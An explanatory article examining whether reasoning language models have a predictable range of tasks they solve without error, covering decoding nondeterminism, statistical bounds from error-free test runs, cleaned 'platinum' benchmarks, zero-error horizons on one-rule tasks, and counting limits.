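# Do reasoning models have a zone of reliability, and what does unreliability mean for autonomous use?

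## What is a zone of reliability, and how could one be shown to exist?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For 17 × 24, it might multiply 17 by 20, multiply 17 by 4 and add the two products. This method works very well on hard mathematics. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both reached a perfect score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Yet reasoning models still make occasional mistakes on grade-school problems. Anyone who wants to give such a model a job without checking the result therefore needs to know whether it has a zone of reliability, meaning a range of tasks that can be described in advance and within which the model can be trusted.

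### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. A decoder, a separate and much simpler piece of software, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats on the longer text.

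*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between rows of the table.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
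| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this system looks up the order in about 64 out of 100 runs.

The decoder picks the tokens of a chain of thought in the same way, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. Two runs on one question can therefore agree for several lines, differ at a single token, and go separate ways from there. A long chain of thought gives the runs many places to part. (A bad draw need not ruin the answer, since later steps can correct it.)

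Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove the problem, although it should in principle, because most software treats that setting as greedy decoding. Computers round intermediate sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On servers that process many users' requests in one batch, the order of addition changes with the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a last-digit difference is enough to swap the two leading tokens when their scores are nearly equal. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but matters a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

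Reasoning models often run into such near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME. All runs used greedy decoding and differed only in the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size, in 12 combinations. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

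### Accuracy, reliability and the two senses of a zone

Imagine two models that each get 99% of 10,000 multiplication problems right. The size-limited model is correct whenever both factors have six digits or fewer, and misses all 100 of the longer problems. The erratic model has a 1% chance of missing any problem, even 7 × 8. A user of the size-limited model can send the longer problems to a calculator and never get a wrong product. With the erratic model, the user can't tell in advance which problems it will miss, so catching its errors means checking all 10,000 answers, and the model saves very little work.

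Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also criticize average success rates on these grounds and propose separate measures to use alongside them. They measure outcome consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p̂ − 1)² from the task's success rate p̂, and averaging over tasks. The size-limited model always succeeds or always fails on a given problem, so it scores exactly 1. The erratic model scores (2 × 0.99 − 1)², about 0.96. Consistency alone doesn't create a zone of reliability, though. A model that failed every time on the same 100 problems, scattered with no visible pattern, would also score 1 and would be no easier to use than the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure predictability separately, by testing whether a system's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

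A zone of reliability, in the strict sense, is a range of tasks on which a model makes no errors. In the tolerant sense, it is a range on which the model makes errors no more often than a stated limit, such as once in 10,000 tasks.

The strict sense is hard to apply to a model that samples its output. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite string of tokens has a probability above zero, including strings that end in a wrong answer. Unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling, or doesn't sample at all, as in greedy decoding, the model's error rate can't be exactly zero on any question, though it may be extremely small. A strict claim therefore makes most sense for a fixed prompt and fixed, reproducible decoding. People who use a model at its ordinary settings nearly always want reliability in the tolerant sense, and the right tolerance depends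 on how much harm an error would do. An error rate of one in 10,000 is more than acceptable for spelling corrections but alarming for drug doses.

A zone of reliability needs a boundary that the user can recognise before asking. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens without one. Early language models failed at sums like "20 + 183", and nobody used them for addition. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people began to rely on them, but a model could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". A limit of 20 digits would be a usable boundary if the model were reliable on sums within it. Defining the zone as "the questions this model gets right" would exclude all errors, but users couldn't tell in advance which questions were in it.

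Some boundaries are real but hard to find. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school word problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem involves a juggler who has some number of balls, of which a fraction are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, at low reasoning effort, and about 82% of its failures on this problem came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 (the answer is 24). A user could avoid most of these errors by not giving the model variants that contain 2/7, but no user would think of that rule unless somebody had mapped the failures first.

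Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, loosens the requirement. In her "safe operating area", the user gets either a correct answer or "I don't know", so abstention, meaning that the model declines the task, is acceptable. The user no longer has to spot the hard questions unaided, because the model has to decline those it would get wrong.

### Measures of difficulty

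People usually picture a zone of reliability as the easy end of some scale. There are several scales, and they disagree.

Zhou and colleagues asked people how hard problems looked and fitted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of average people the participants would expect to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99. Most participants were not experts, so ratings in specialised subjects cluster near 100, which makes it hard to tell a routine question from a research problem.

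Human success rates measure difficulty by people's results instead of their expectations. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The accuracy of the open model Aya Expanse 32B rises from 17.8% on the puzzles that all three judgments missed to 46.8% on those that all three got right, so the human scale partly predicts this model's accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three missed. When a model is better than the people whose results set the scale, the hardest level of the scale is of little use for assessing that model.

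Measuring difficulty by problem size, such as the number of digits in a sum or letters in an anagram, requires no human participants. A similar measure is the number of steps, and when adding numbers, the natural step to count is the carry. Digit counts and carry counts can rank the same problems differently. For example, 4,321,034 + 5,512,641 has seven digits on each side and no carries, while 87 + 46 has two digits on each side and two carries. If a model makes mistakes only when it has to carry, plotting its errors against digits shows errors at every length and seemingly no zone of reliability, while plotting them against carries shows an error-free region at zero. Step counts also miss some differences between problems. Every variant of the juggler problem takes the same two multiplications, so the count doesn't show that 2/7 is special.

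Human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs for a task, is a suitable measure for work such as repairing a program, which has no obvious size to count. But it groups together tasks that are long for different reasons. An hour-long task might be retyping a table, which requires no ideas, or finding the one idea that a proof needs.

A model can supply ratings too. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model rated every task on a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10, in a separate call and without solving it. The models could pick out the very hardest tasks, but on the rest their ratings barely tracked their own success.

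Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model fails on the instances people find hard and succeeds on those they find easy. When concordance is high, users can use their own sense of difficulty to judge where a zone of reliability ends. Concordance varies a lot by task. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in word-finding puzzles, models miss words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people find them easily. On hard-to-parse sentences, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) finds that larger models mostly match people better on which structures are difficult, but that models have particular trouble with garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation.

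High concordance doesn't guarantee a zone of reliability. If a model's accuracy fell smoothly from 97% on the problems people find easiest to 10% on those they find hardest, its errors would follow the human order of difficulty, but it would have no zone at a tolerance of one error in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this combination in models released up to 2023. Human difficulty predicted errors, but errors still occurred on the easiest problems.

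### What a run without errors can show

Suppose somebody has fixed the boundary, draws n problems at random from inside it, and gets n correct answers. Call the true error rate ε. The chance of a correct answer on one problem is 1 − ε, and the chance of n correct answers in n independent trials is (1 − ε)^n. If ε were large, a clean run would be a fluke. The usual convention rules out every error rate that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time, and the largest rate left standing satisfies

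(1 − ε)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε, so ε ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small drug trials in which no patient has had a side effect. They warn doctors not to conclude from such a trial that the drug is harmless.

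| Error-free trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per million tasks at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Even if the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME are treated as a random sample of such problems, a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 10%. Running the same 30 problems again adds no new ones. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a larger sample, in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language and revised their output until it met the language's rules. All 604 cases succeeded, which still puts the upper bound on the failure rate only just below 0.5%.

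No finite number of trials brings the bound to zero. However long a model runs without an error, some error rate above zero could easily have produced that result. A model that errs once in 100,000 tasks, for example, gets through 30,000 of them without a mistake about 74% of the time. Very small tolerances also take many trials to verify, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that a target of one failure in a billion requires roughly three billion runs without a failure. Measuring a small error rate takes more trials than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million trials.

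Ordinary tests are far too short to show that a zone of reliability exists. On variants of one of Kim and colleagues' word problems, with the majority of 16 answers taken each time, gpt-oss-20b erred on 0.0254% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 0.0614%, more than twice as often. In a test of 1,000 variants, each model would more likely than not make no mistakes. The way around this limit is to replace sampling with either a test of every instance in a small enough range under fixed decoding or a proof.

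The 3/n bound also depends on conditions that tests of language models often fail to meet. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that these tests rarely consist of many independent samples, because the questions share structure and the outputs are correlated. Three thousand rewordings of ten problems are closer to ten trials than to three thousand. The problems also have to come from the same mix that the model will face in use; a clean run on fractions that never included 2/7 would have given the juggler's user no evidence about 2/7. Finally, the test has to be able to detect errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever the count is zero, and the same check is needed when an automatic answer-checker finds no errors.

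The tester must also set the boundary before the test. If a tester sees that all of a model's mistakes fall above 12 digits and then declares a zone up to 12, the correct answers within that zone helped determine the boundary. They can't also count as the n clean trials, so the tester needs a fresh sample.

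## Do reasoning models solve simple problems without any errors?

The best-known search for an error-free region mostly predates reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the fully open BLOOM family. Some were trained only to continue text, while others, including GPT-4, were also trained to follow instructions.

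The models worked on five kinds of task. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, and answered science questions that ran from basic facts to graduate level. They also did small office tasks, such as extracting the domain from an email address or shortening the talks on an agenda. Each model got every question in 15 wordings at temperature zero, which produced about 4.2 million answers in total. Zhou and colleagues then sorted the questions into 30 groups by how hard people expected them to be.

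The models made errors even on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science was the only subject in which GPT-4 was almost error-free up to medium difficulty. Moros-Daval, one of the researchers, said in the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that there was no "safe zone" in which the models could be trusted to work perfectly.

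"Easy" here means easy compared with other questions in the same task. Zhou and colleagues print three of their city questions, and even the one about Toronto has a difficulty of 92 out of 100, so a model that misses it hasn't failed at something most people can do. The GPT models' errors on short anagrams are better evidence of failure on simple problems.

The older models often gave what Zhou and colleagues call avoidant answers, which are refusals, evasions or text that didn't address the question. GPT-4 almost never did, but it gave plausible wrong answers in place of many of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused both the errors on simple problems and this shift to wrong answers while pursuing other goals. Larger training sets tend to contain more difficult material, which may crowd out the simple cases, and training with human feedback has usually penalised answers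 that hedge.

A second experiment tested whether people could catch the models' errors. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and marked the answer correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer, and participants made it rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, which are easy to check because the letters either match or don't. On hard questions they often accepted wrong answers, even though they could tell the questions were hard. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist checking chemistry might do better. But the result rules out the simplest remedy, letting the model answer everything and relying on ordinary users to catch its mistakes.

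Zhou and colleagues note that they left out models with sophisticated reasoning techniques, which might behave differently. In an online document, they added examples from o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. o1-preview turned "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it answered "mummy", which has the wrong letters, instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest 1% of tasks, the two models worked for between 50 and more than 140 seconds and then gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. These examples, which the document describes as anecdotal, show that a reasoning model can solve a very hard anagram and miss a five-letter one, but they don't show how often that happens.

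### Cleaning the old benchmarks

To measure how often reasoning models get simple problems wrong, a tester needs easy questions with a trustworthy answer key, and many of the standard question sets, called benchmarks, don't have one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers stop using a benchmark. A new benchmark starts out hard, but models improve until their scores level off at around 90 to 95%. Researchers then call it saturated, attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the answer key, and move on to a harder benchmark.

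The assumption that reasoning models solve simple problems without any errors is convenient, but it is hard to check from a benchmark score alone. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that never errs scores about 95%. A model that errs on 1% of the correctly keyed questions scores about 94%, which wouldn't look alarming because the key's error rate is five times the model's. Yet at a tolerance of one error in a thousand, the second model has no zone of reliability on these questions.

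Vendrow and colleagues took questions from fifteen benchmarks in mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They gave each question to several leading models and read it themselves whenever at least one model disagreed with the answer key. If only the key was wrong, they corrected it. For example, one question begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2. They discarded defective questions, such as a problem with ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Of 3,662 questions, they discarded 662, more than half of them from the image benchmark, and kept 3,000. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, where a score of 100% should be possible.

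The researchers tested 24 models in January 2025. The table gives the errors of four of the reasoning models. The last two rows are for models without reasoning training, which the researchers asked to think step by step. The four easiest mathematics sets contain one- and two-step word problems, GSM8K contains longer grade-school problems, and the Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to.

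| Model | Four easiest mathematics sets (694 questions) | GSM8K (274) | High-school mathematics (268) | Winograd pronouns (195) | All 14 text sets (2,752) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| o1, medium effort | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 39 |
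| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7 | 4 | 22 | 10 | 65 |

Reasoning training clearly helped with mathematics. On the high-school problems, the two models without it made more than 20 errors each, while the four reasoning models in the table made at most two each. It helped much less with working out what a pronoun refers to, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, did better than all four reasoning models. One question that o3-mini missed says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" is the pen or the coffee.

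o1 at high effort was the best of the 24. Its 13 errors on text come to about 0.5%, and five of them fell in a single reading set of 164 questions. It also got 10 of 248 yes-or-no questions about images wrong.

The most promising candidate for a zone of reliability is the column with no errors. Under the 3/n bound, 694 correct answers rule out error rates above about 0.43%, or one in 230. That is a fairly weak guarantee for sums that a child can do, and even this bound is too favorable to the model. The four sets were grouped partly because of the results, since o1 got everything in them right and then missed two problems in the next set. The sets also contain many problems of the same type, which the bound treats as independent. Lowering the effort setting from high to medium produced one error.

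With counts this small, correcting a single label can matter. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions where some model had disagreed with the answer key, so a defective question that every model answered "correctly" would remain in the dataset. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, lists further updates to several of the sets, including GSM8K, in the weeks after the paper appeared.

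### Have later models stopped making these errors?

All the models in the table are now old, and later results come from different tests with different weaknesses. Together, these later results suggest that the error rate has fallen, but they don't show by how much.

Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) is a leaderboard for a set of 500 algebra, probability and trigonometry problems. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was in first place with 96.4%, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 were within half a point of it. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new models because it was saturated. A score of 96.4% means that 18 answers were marked wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model or the answer key was at fault in each case. A year earlier, Vendrow and colleagues had criticised the practice of retiring benchmarks without checking the remaining errors. Their method would answer the question in an afternoon or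 two, since there are only 18 answers to read.

A reliable model should still solve a problem after it is reworded, as long as the mathematics stays the same. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested this with 34 models on a benchmark of competition problems that many people regard as saturated. The smaller models lost 9 to 11% in accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were "comparatively stable", though a model with a stable score can still make a constant number of errors. In May 2026, *GSM-SEM* reported the same kind of test on grade-school problems. The rewritten problems kept the original calculation and answer, and people had validated all of them. The 14 models tested did consistently worse on them than on the originals.

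Models show a similar weakness in following instructions, a much simpler task than mathematics. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed on all ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words in a response, GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy and 88% on reliable@10. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83% and 40%. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4% of the time, it would have passed all ten only about 66% of the time, so its failures seem to be concentrated on particular instructions.

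Kim and colleagues measured a far lower error rate for gpt-oss-20b, about one in 4,000 with majority voting over 16 answers. But that rate is for variants of a single word problem, and school word problems in general are much more varied.

None of these results gives an error rate for a 2026 frontier model on a broad set of easy problems with checked answers. A reasonable guess is that the best models now err on well under one in 200 questions like those in the platinum sets, where o1 already came close to that rate. For unsupervised use, the most important question is whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and that is still unknown.

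### Do models now fail where people fail?

Rare errors would do less harm if they fell on questions that people also find hard, because a user would know when to be careful. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested this with 160 items that require abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short everyday story and two possible explanations of what happened between them. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

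Arthur gave the items to 120 people and to eight open models, seven of them reasoning models, run with greedy decoding and default reasoning effort. People chose the right explanation 78.8% of the time overall. Their accuracy was 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Similarly, people were right 84.6% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on items that at least three quarters got wrong.

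The models also tended to write longer chains of thought on questions that took people longer, even after Arthur adjusted for text length. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the eight, and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only one without reasoning training. So a long chain of thought might be a rough warning that people would also find the question hard.

This result is more encouraging than what Zhou and colleagues found in 2024, although agreement breaks down on some other tasks, such as the word-finding puzzles described earlier. But it doesn't establish a zone of reliability. Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty concordance, which they stress is different from a correlation, gives a perfect score only to a model that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. Arthur's averages would look much the same if DeepSeek-R1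 had failed mostly on hard items but also on two or three that nearly everybody got right, and a user would need to know about those two or three.

Flawed items may also explain part of the agreement between people and models. With two options, 47.8% is about what people would score by guessing. An item on which people split evenly may be difficult, or it may have no clearly better answer, and a wrong answer key would make both people and models appear wrong. The dataset's creators had also kept the items that a language model was worst at telling apart, which can favour badly written items as well as difficult ones. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models reason about the stories instead of recalling the answers. That may be right, but nobody has cleaned these 160 items as Vendrow and colleagues cleaned theirs.

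### Are the remaining errors real?

People who believe that reasoning models have mastered simple problems can argue, with a good deal of evidence, that the remaining errors come from flawed questions. In the simple word-problem set SVAMP, 77% of the apparent errors disappeared when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the questions. Zhou and colleagues' science questions have similar problems. One asks what shining a light through a diamond can do, and both "make a lot of bright lights shine" and "summon a brilliant wave of colour" are defensible answers.

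Benchmarks on hard subjects also contain errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded frontier models' answers on six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six benchmarks. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the apparent model errors they audited. On two of the benchmarks, the main problem was the grading.

The share of apparent model errors that are really faults in the benchmark should grow over time, because models improve while a benchmark's faults stay the same. If a 2026 model has a raw score of 96%, its true error rate is probably well below 4%.

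But the objection can't explain all the errors. Cleaning removed only 48% of the apparent errors on GSM8K, 10% of those on the Winograd questions and 5% of those in high-school mathematics. Vendrow and colleagues checked every remaining error by hand. Human experts had separately re-annotated a hundred of the same high-school questions, and the two teams disagreed on only one. Vendrow and colleagues say an expert had changed the correct answer to that question into a wrong one.

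Some errors are indisputable because they are visible in the model's own working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, but then rounded up to 738, reasoning that the school can't hire a fraction of a bus.

Other errors do come from questions that contain a trap. A pen is normally what is full of ink, so the coffee question steers the reader towards the wrong answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, adding a red herring to the tasks on a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Among tasks that a model otherwise solved at least half the time, the drop was about 21 points, and it was largest on the tasks that the models had rated as easy.

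Errors on questions with a planted red herring matter, even though it is fair to call these trick questions. Emails, contracts and medical notes are full of irrelevant details, and nobody removes them before giving the text to a model. The objection is more reasonable for questions optimised specifically to make a model fail, since ordinary users rarely write those. Vendrow and colleagues exclude such questions for this reason.

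Grading faults are the easiest of the three to deal with. For the reading questions, Vendrow and colleagues listed the acceptable answers by hand, so that "Salma Hayek" counts as well as "Salma Hayek Pinault", and tried different prompts until no model failed only because of its answer's format. Problems whose answers a short program can compute are safer still, because they don't depend on a human answer key that could be wrong or on wording that could be disputed. GPT-5.2 has made mistakes on these problems too, including when judging whether a short string of digits contains an even number of ones and whether a row of brackets is balanced.

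## Where does error-free performance end on tasks with one simple rule?

A task with a computable answer leaves no room for argument about the answer key. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan call tests built on such tasks mechanical, meaning that the input is artificial, the rule is elementary, the answer is exact, and the tester can generate unlimited new instances. Lack of knowledge can't explain a model's failure on such a test, and the model can't have memorised the answers to all the longer instances.

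These tasks also have a natural measure of size, and at small sizes a tester can try every instance. For example, there are only 32 five-digit strings of ones and zeros, and a tester who tries them all doesn't need the 3/n bound.

### The zero-error horizon

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, turns this kind of exhaustive test into a measure. The tester fixes a model, a type of problem and a prompt, and uses greedy decoding. Let Bₙ be the set of all instances of size n, Tₙ the set of all instances of size n or smaller, and C the set of instances that the model answers correctly. The zero-error horizon is then

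ZEH = max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }.

The horizon is the largest size up to which the model gets every instance right. At the next size up, the model gets at least one instance wrong, and Sato calls such an instance a limiter. A single limiter proves that the horizon is no longer than claimed, and anyone with access to the model can check it by sending the same question.

Sato published horizons for GPT-5.2 on four tasks in January 2026. The table adds the number of instances inside each horizon, which follows from the definitions.

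| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Instances inside it | Limiter | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity (is the number of ones even or odd?) | Length of string | 4 | 30 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced brackets | Length of string | 10 | 2,046 | Five opening brackets, then six closing ones | Not balanced | Balanced |
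| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | 75 at most | Five points joined by four lines | 2 colours | 3 colours |

In the colouring task, the model has to find the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. In the limiter, point 1 is joined to points 2, 4 and 5, and point 2 is also joined to point 3. Two colours are enough, with points 1 and 3 red and the others blue.

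The multiplication result is a zone of reliability in the strict sense, at least for one prompt. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products right, and a user can easily tell whether both factors are 126 or less. The parity horizon is nearly useless by comparison, since it covers only 30 strings. So horizons can't be compared across tasks, and a horizon of 10 for brackets doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 is better at brackets than at colouring.

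A horizon also doesn't show how often the model fails beyond it. GPT-5.2 might get one three-digit product in ten wrong, or one in ten thousand. Sato acknowledges that this makes the measure unstable. If a model with a horizon of 100 misses one problem of size 10 after a slight modification, its horizon drops to 9. Sato argues that an alarm should be sensitive, which seems right for a nuclear plant but less so for comparing two models.

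Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer. There are about 2.2 trillion bracket strings of up to 40 characters, too many to test a horizon of 40 by trying them all. Sato describes shortcuts that make the calculation up to about ten times faster on open models, but expects that a full solution will need mathematical or formal methods.

### How much depends on the wording

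The definition of a horizon includes the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the horizon. Sato measured multiplication horizons for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, using five wordings of the request, all of which asked for the number alone. The last column gives accuracy with the first wording on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99.

| Model (billions of parameters) | "a*b=" | "Compute a x b" | "What is the product of a and b?" | "Evaluate: a * b" | "a x b = ?" | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 |
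|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 55.0% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 75.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 79.3% |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 93.2% |
| 14 | 26 | 41 | 41 | 31 | 43 | 97.1% |
| 32 | 33 | 46 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 98.6% |
| 72 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 43 | 98.6% |

The prompt's wording hardly affects the 7-billion-parameter model, but the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter model ranges from 26 to 43 depending on the wording. For critical uses, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and adopting the lowest value. That is sensible, but an untested wording could still give a lower one. In real use, the product would also appear within an invoice or a chain of thought, and each such context is in effect a new prompt.

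Accuracy predicts the horizon poorly. With the first wording, the 3-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the 1.5-billion-parameter model but has a shorter horizon. The two largest models made 140 and 141 errors, but their horizons are 33 and 42.

The 72-billion-parameter model's errors aren't scattered at random. It missed about 1.4% of the products up to 99 × 99, but none of the 1,764 products with both factors up to 42. If the errors were random, about 25 would fall in that range, and the chance of finding none there would be less than one in a billion. So with this prompt and decoding method, the model makes no errors when both factors are small enough.

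Sato argues that the horizon is more objective than accuracy because the tester doesn't choose a range of problem sizes. A researcher could make the 7-billion-parameter model look about as good as the 72-billion one by reporting accuracy only up to 20 × 20, where the two are nearly equal. The horizons of 22 and 42 can't be adjusted this way. But the tester still chooses how to measure size, and counting carries instead would give a different horizon.

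### Was GPT-5.2 reasoning when it failed?

GPT-5.2 almost certainly produced the horizons in the table (126, 4, 10 and 4) with its reasoning switched off. Sato's printed prompt for the model reads "Answer with only the integer" and doesn't set a level of reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the default effort is "none", and developers can set the temperature only at that level. Greedy decoding normally requires setting the temperature.

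The test ran GPT-5.2 without its chain of thought, which matters a lot for interpreting the results. Most people couldn't give 127 × 82 instantly either. They would work it out on paper, as the model would in its chain of thought. The results are still relevant to software that calls the model at its default setting, which may well include many products whose developers never changed the effort level.

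Sato has much less evidence about GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. On 22 January 2026, GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version in the ChatGPT web interface that writes a chain of thought, often wrongly judged the eleven-bracket string to be balanced. Sato says that the interface gives varying answers and that the failure appeared frequently "after trying many patterns", but doesn't report the number of attempts or the share that failed. These trials show that reasoning doesn't always prevent the error, but they can't be used to estimate a horizon or an error rate.

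Testers can't apply the strict definition to GPT-5.2 with reasoning on through OpenAI's ordinary interface, because it doesn't let them request greedy decoding. They could run every string of up to ten brackets many times and report how often the model fails, but that would measure reliability in the tolerant sense. The best available evidence on how reasoning affects performance on one-rule tasks comes from a separate experiment on counting.

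### How far can models count?

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, the latest version of their counting study, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical letters in a comma-separated row. They asked once at each length, starting with one letter and stopping once the model was clearly wrong more often than right. The models had no tools. Many were tested both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements.

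Each measurement is a list of right and wrong answers in order of length. To find where counting breaks down, Dai and Fan try every possible place to cut the list in two. If the first k of n answers include c₁ correct ones and the rest include c₂, the fractions correct on the two sides are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the cut is

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

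The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. Two rates always fit a list at least as well as one rate does, so Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than ln n.

Suppose a model counts correctly at lengths 1 to 3, makes a mistake at 4, is right at 5 and 6, and is wrong from 7 to 10. The best cut comes after 6, with five of six answers correct before it and none after. This cut improves the log-likelihood by about 4.2, which exceeds ln 10 (about 2.3), so the capacity is 6. A strict horizon would be 3.

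Every model whose limit the test could determine eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Newer models are only slightly better. The median limit was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for those from 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can accept at once, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Some models did much worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached only about 157.

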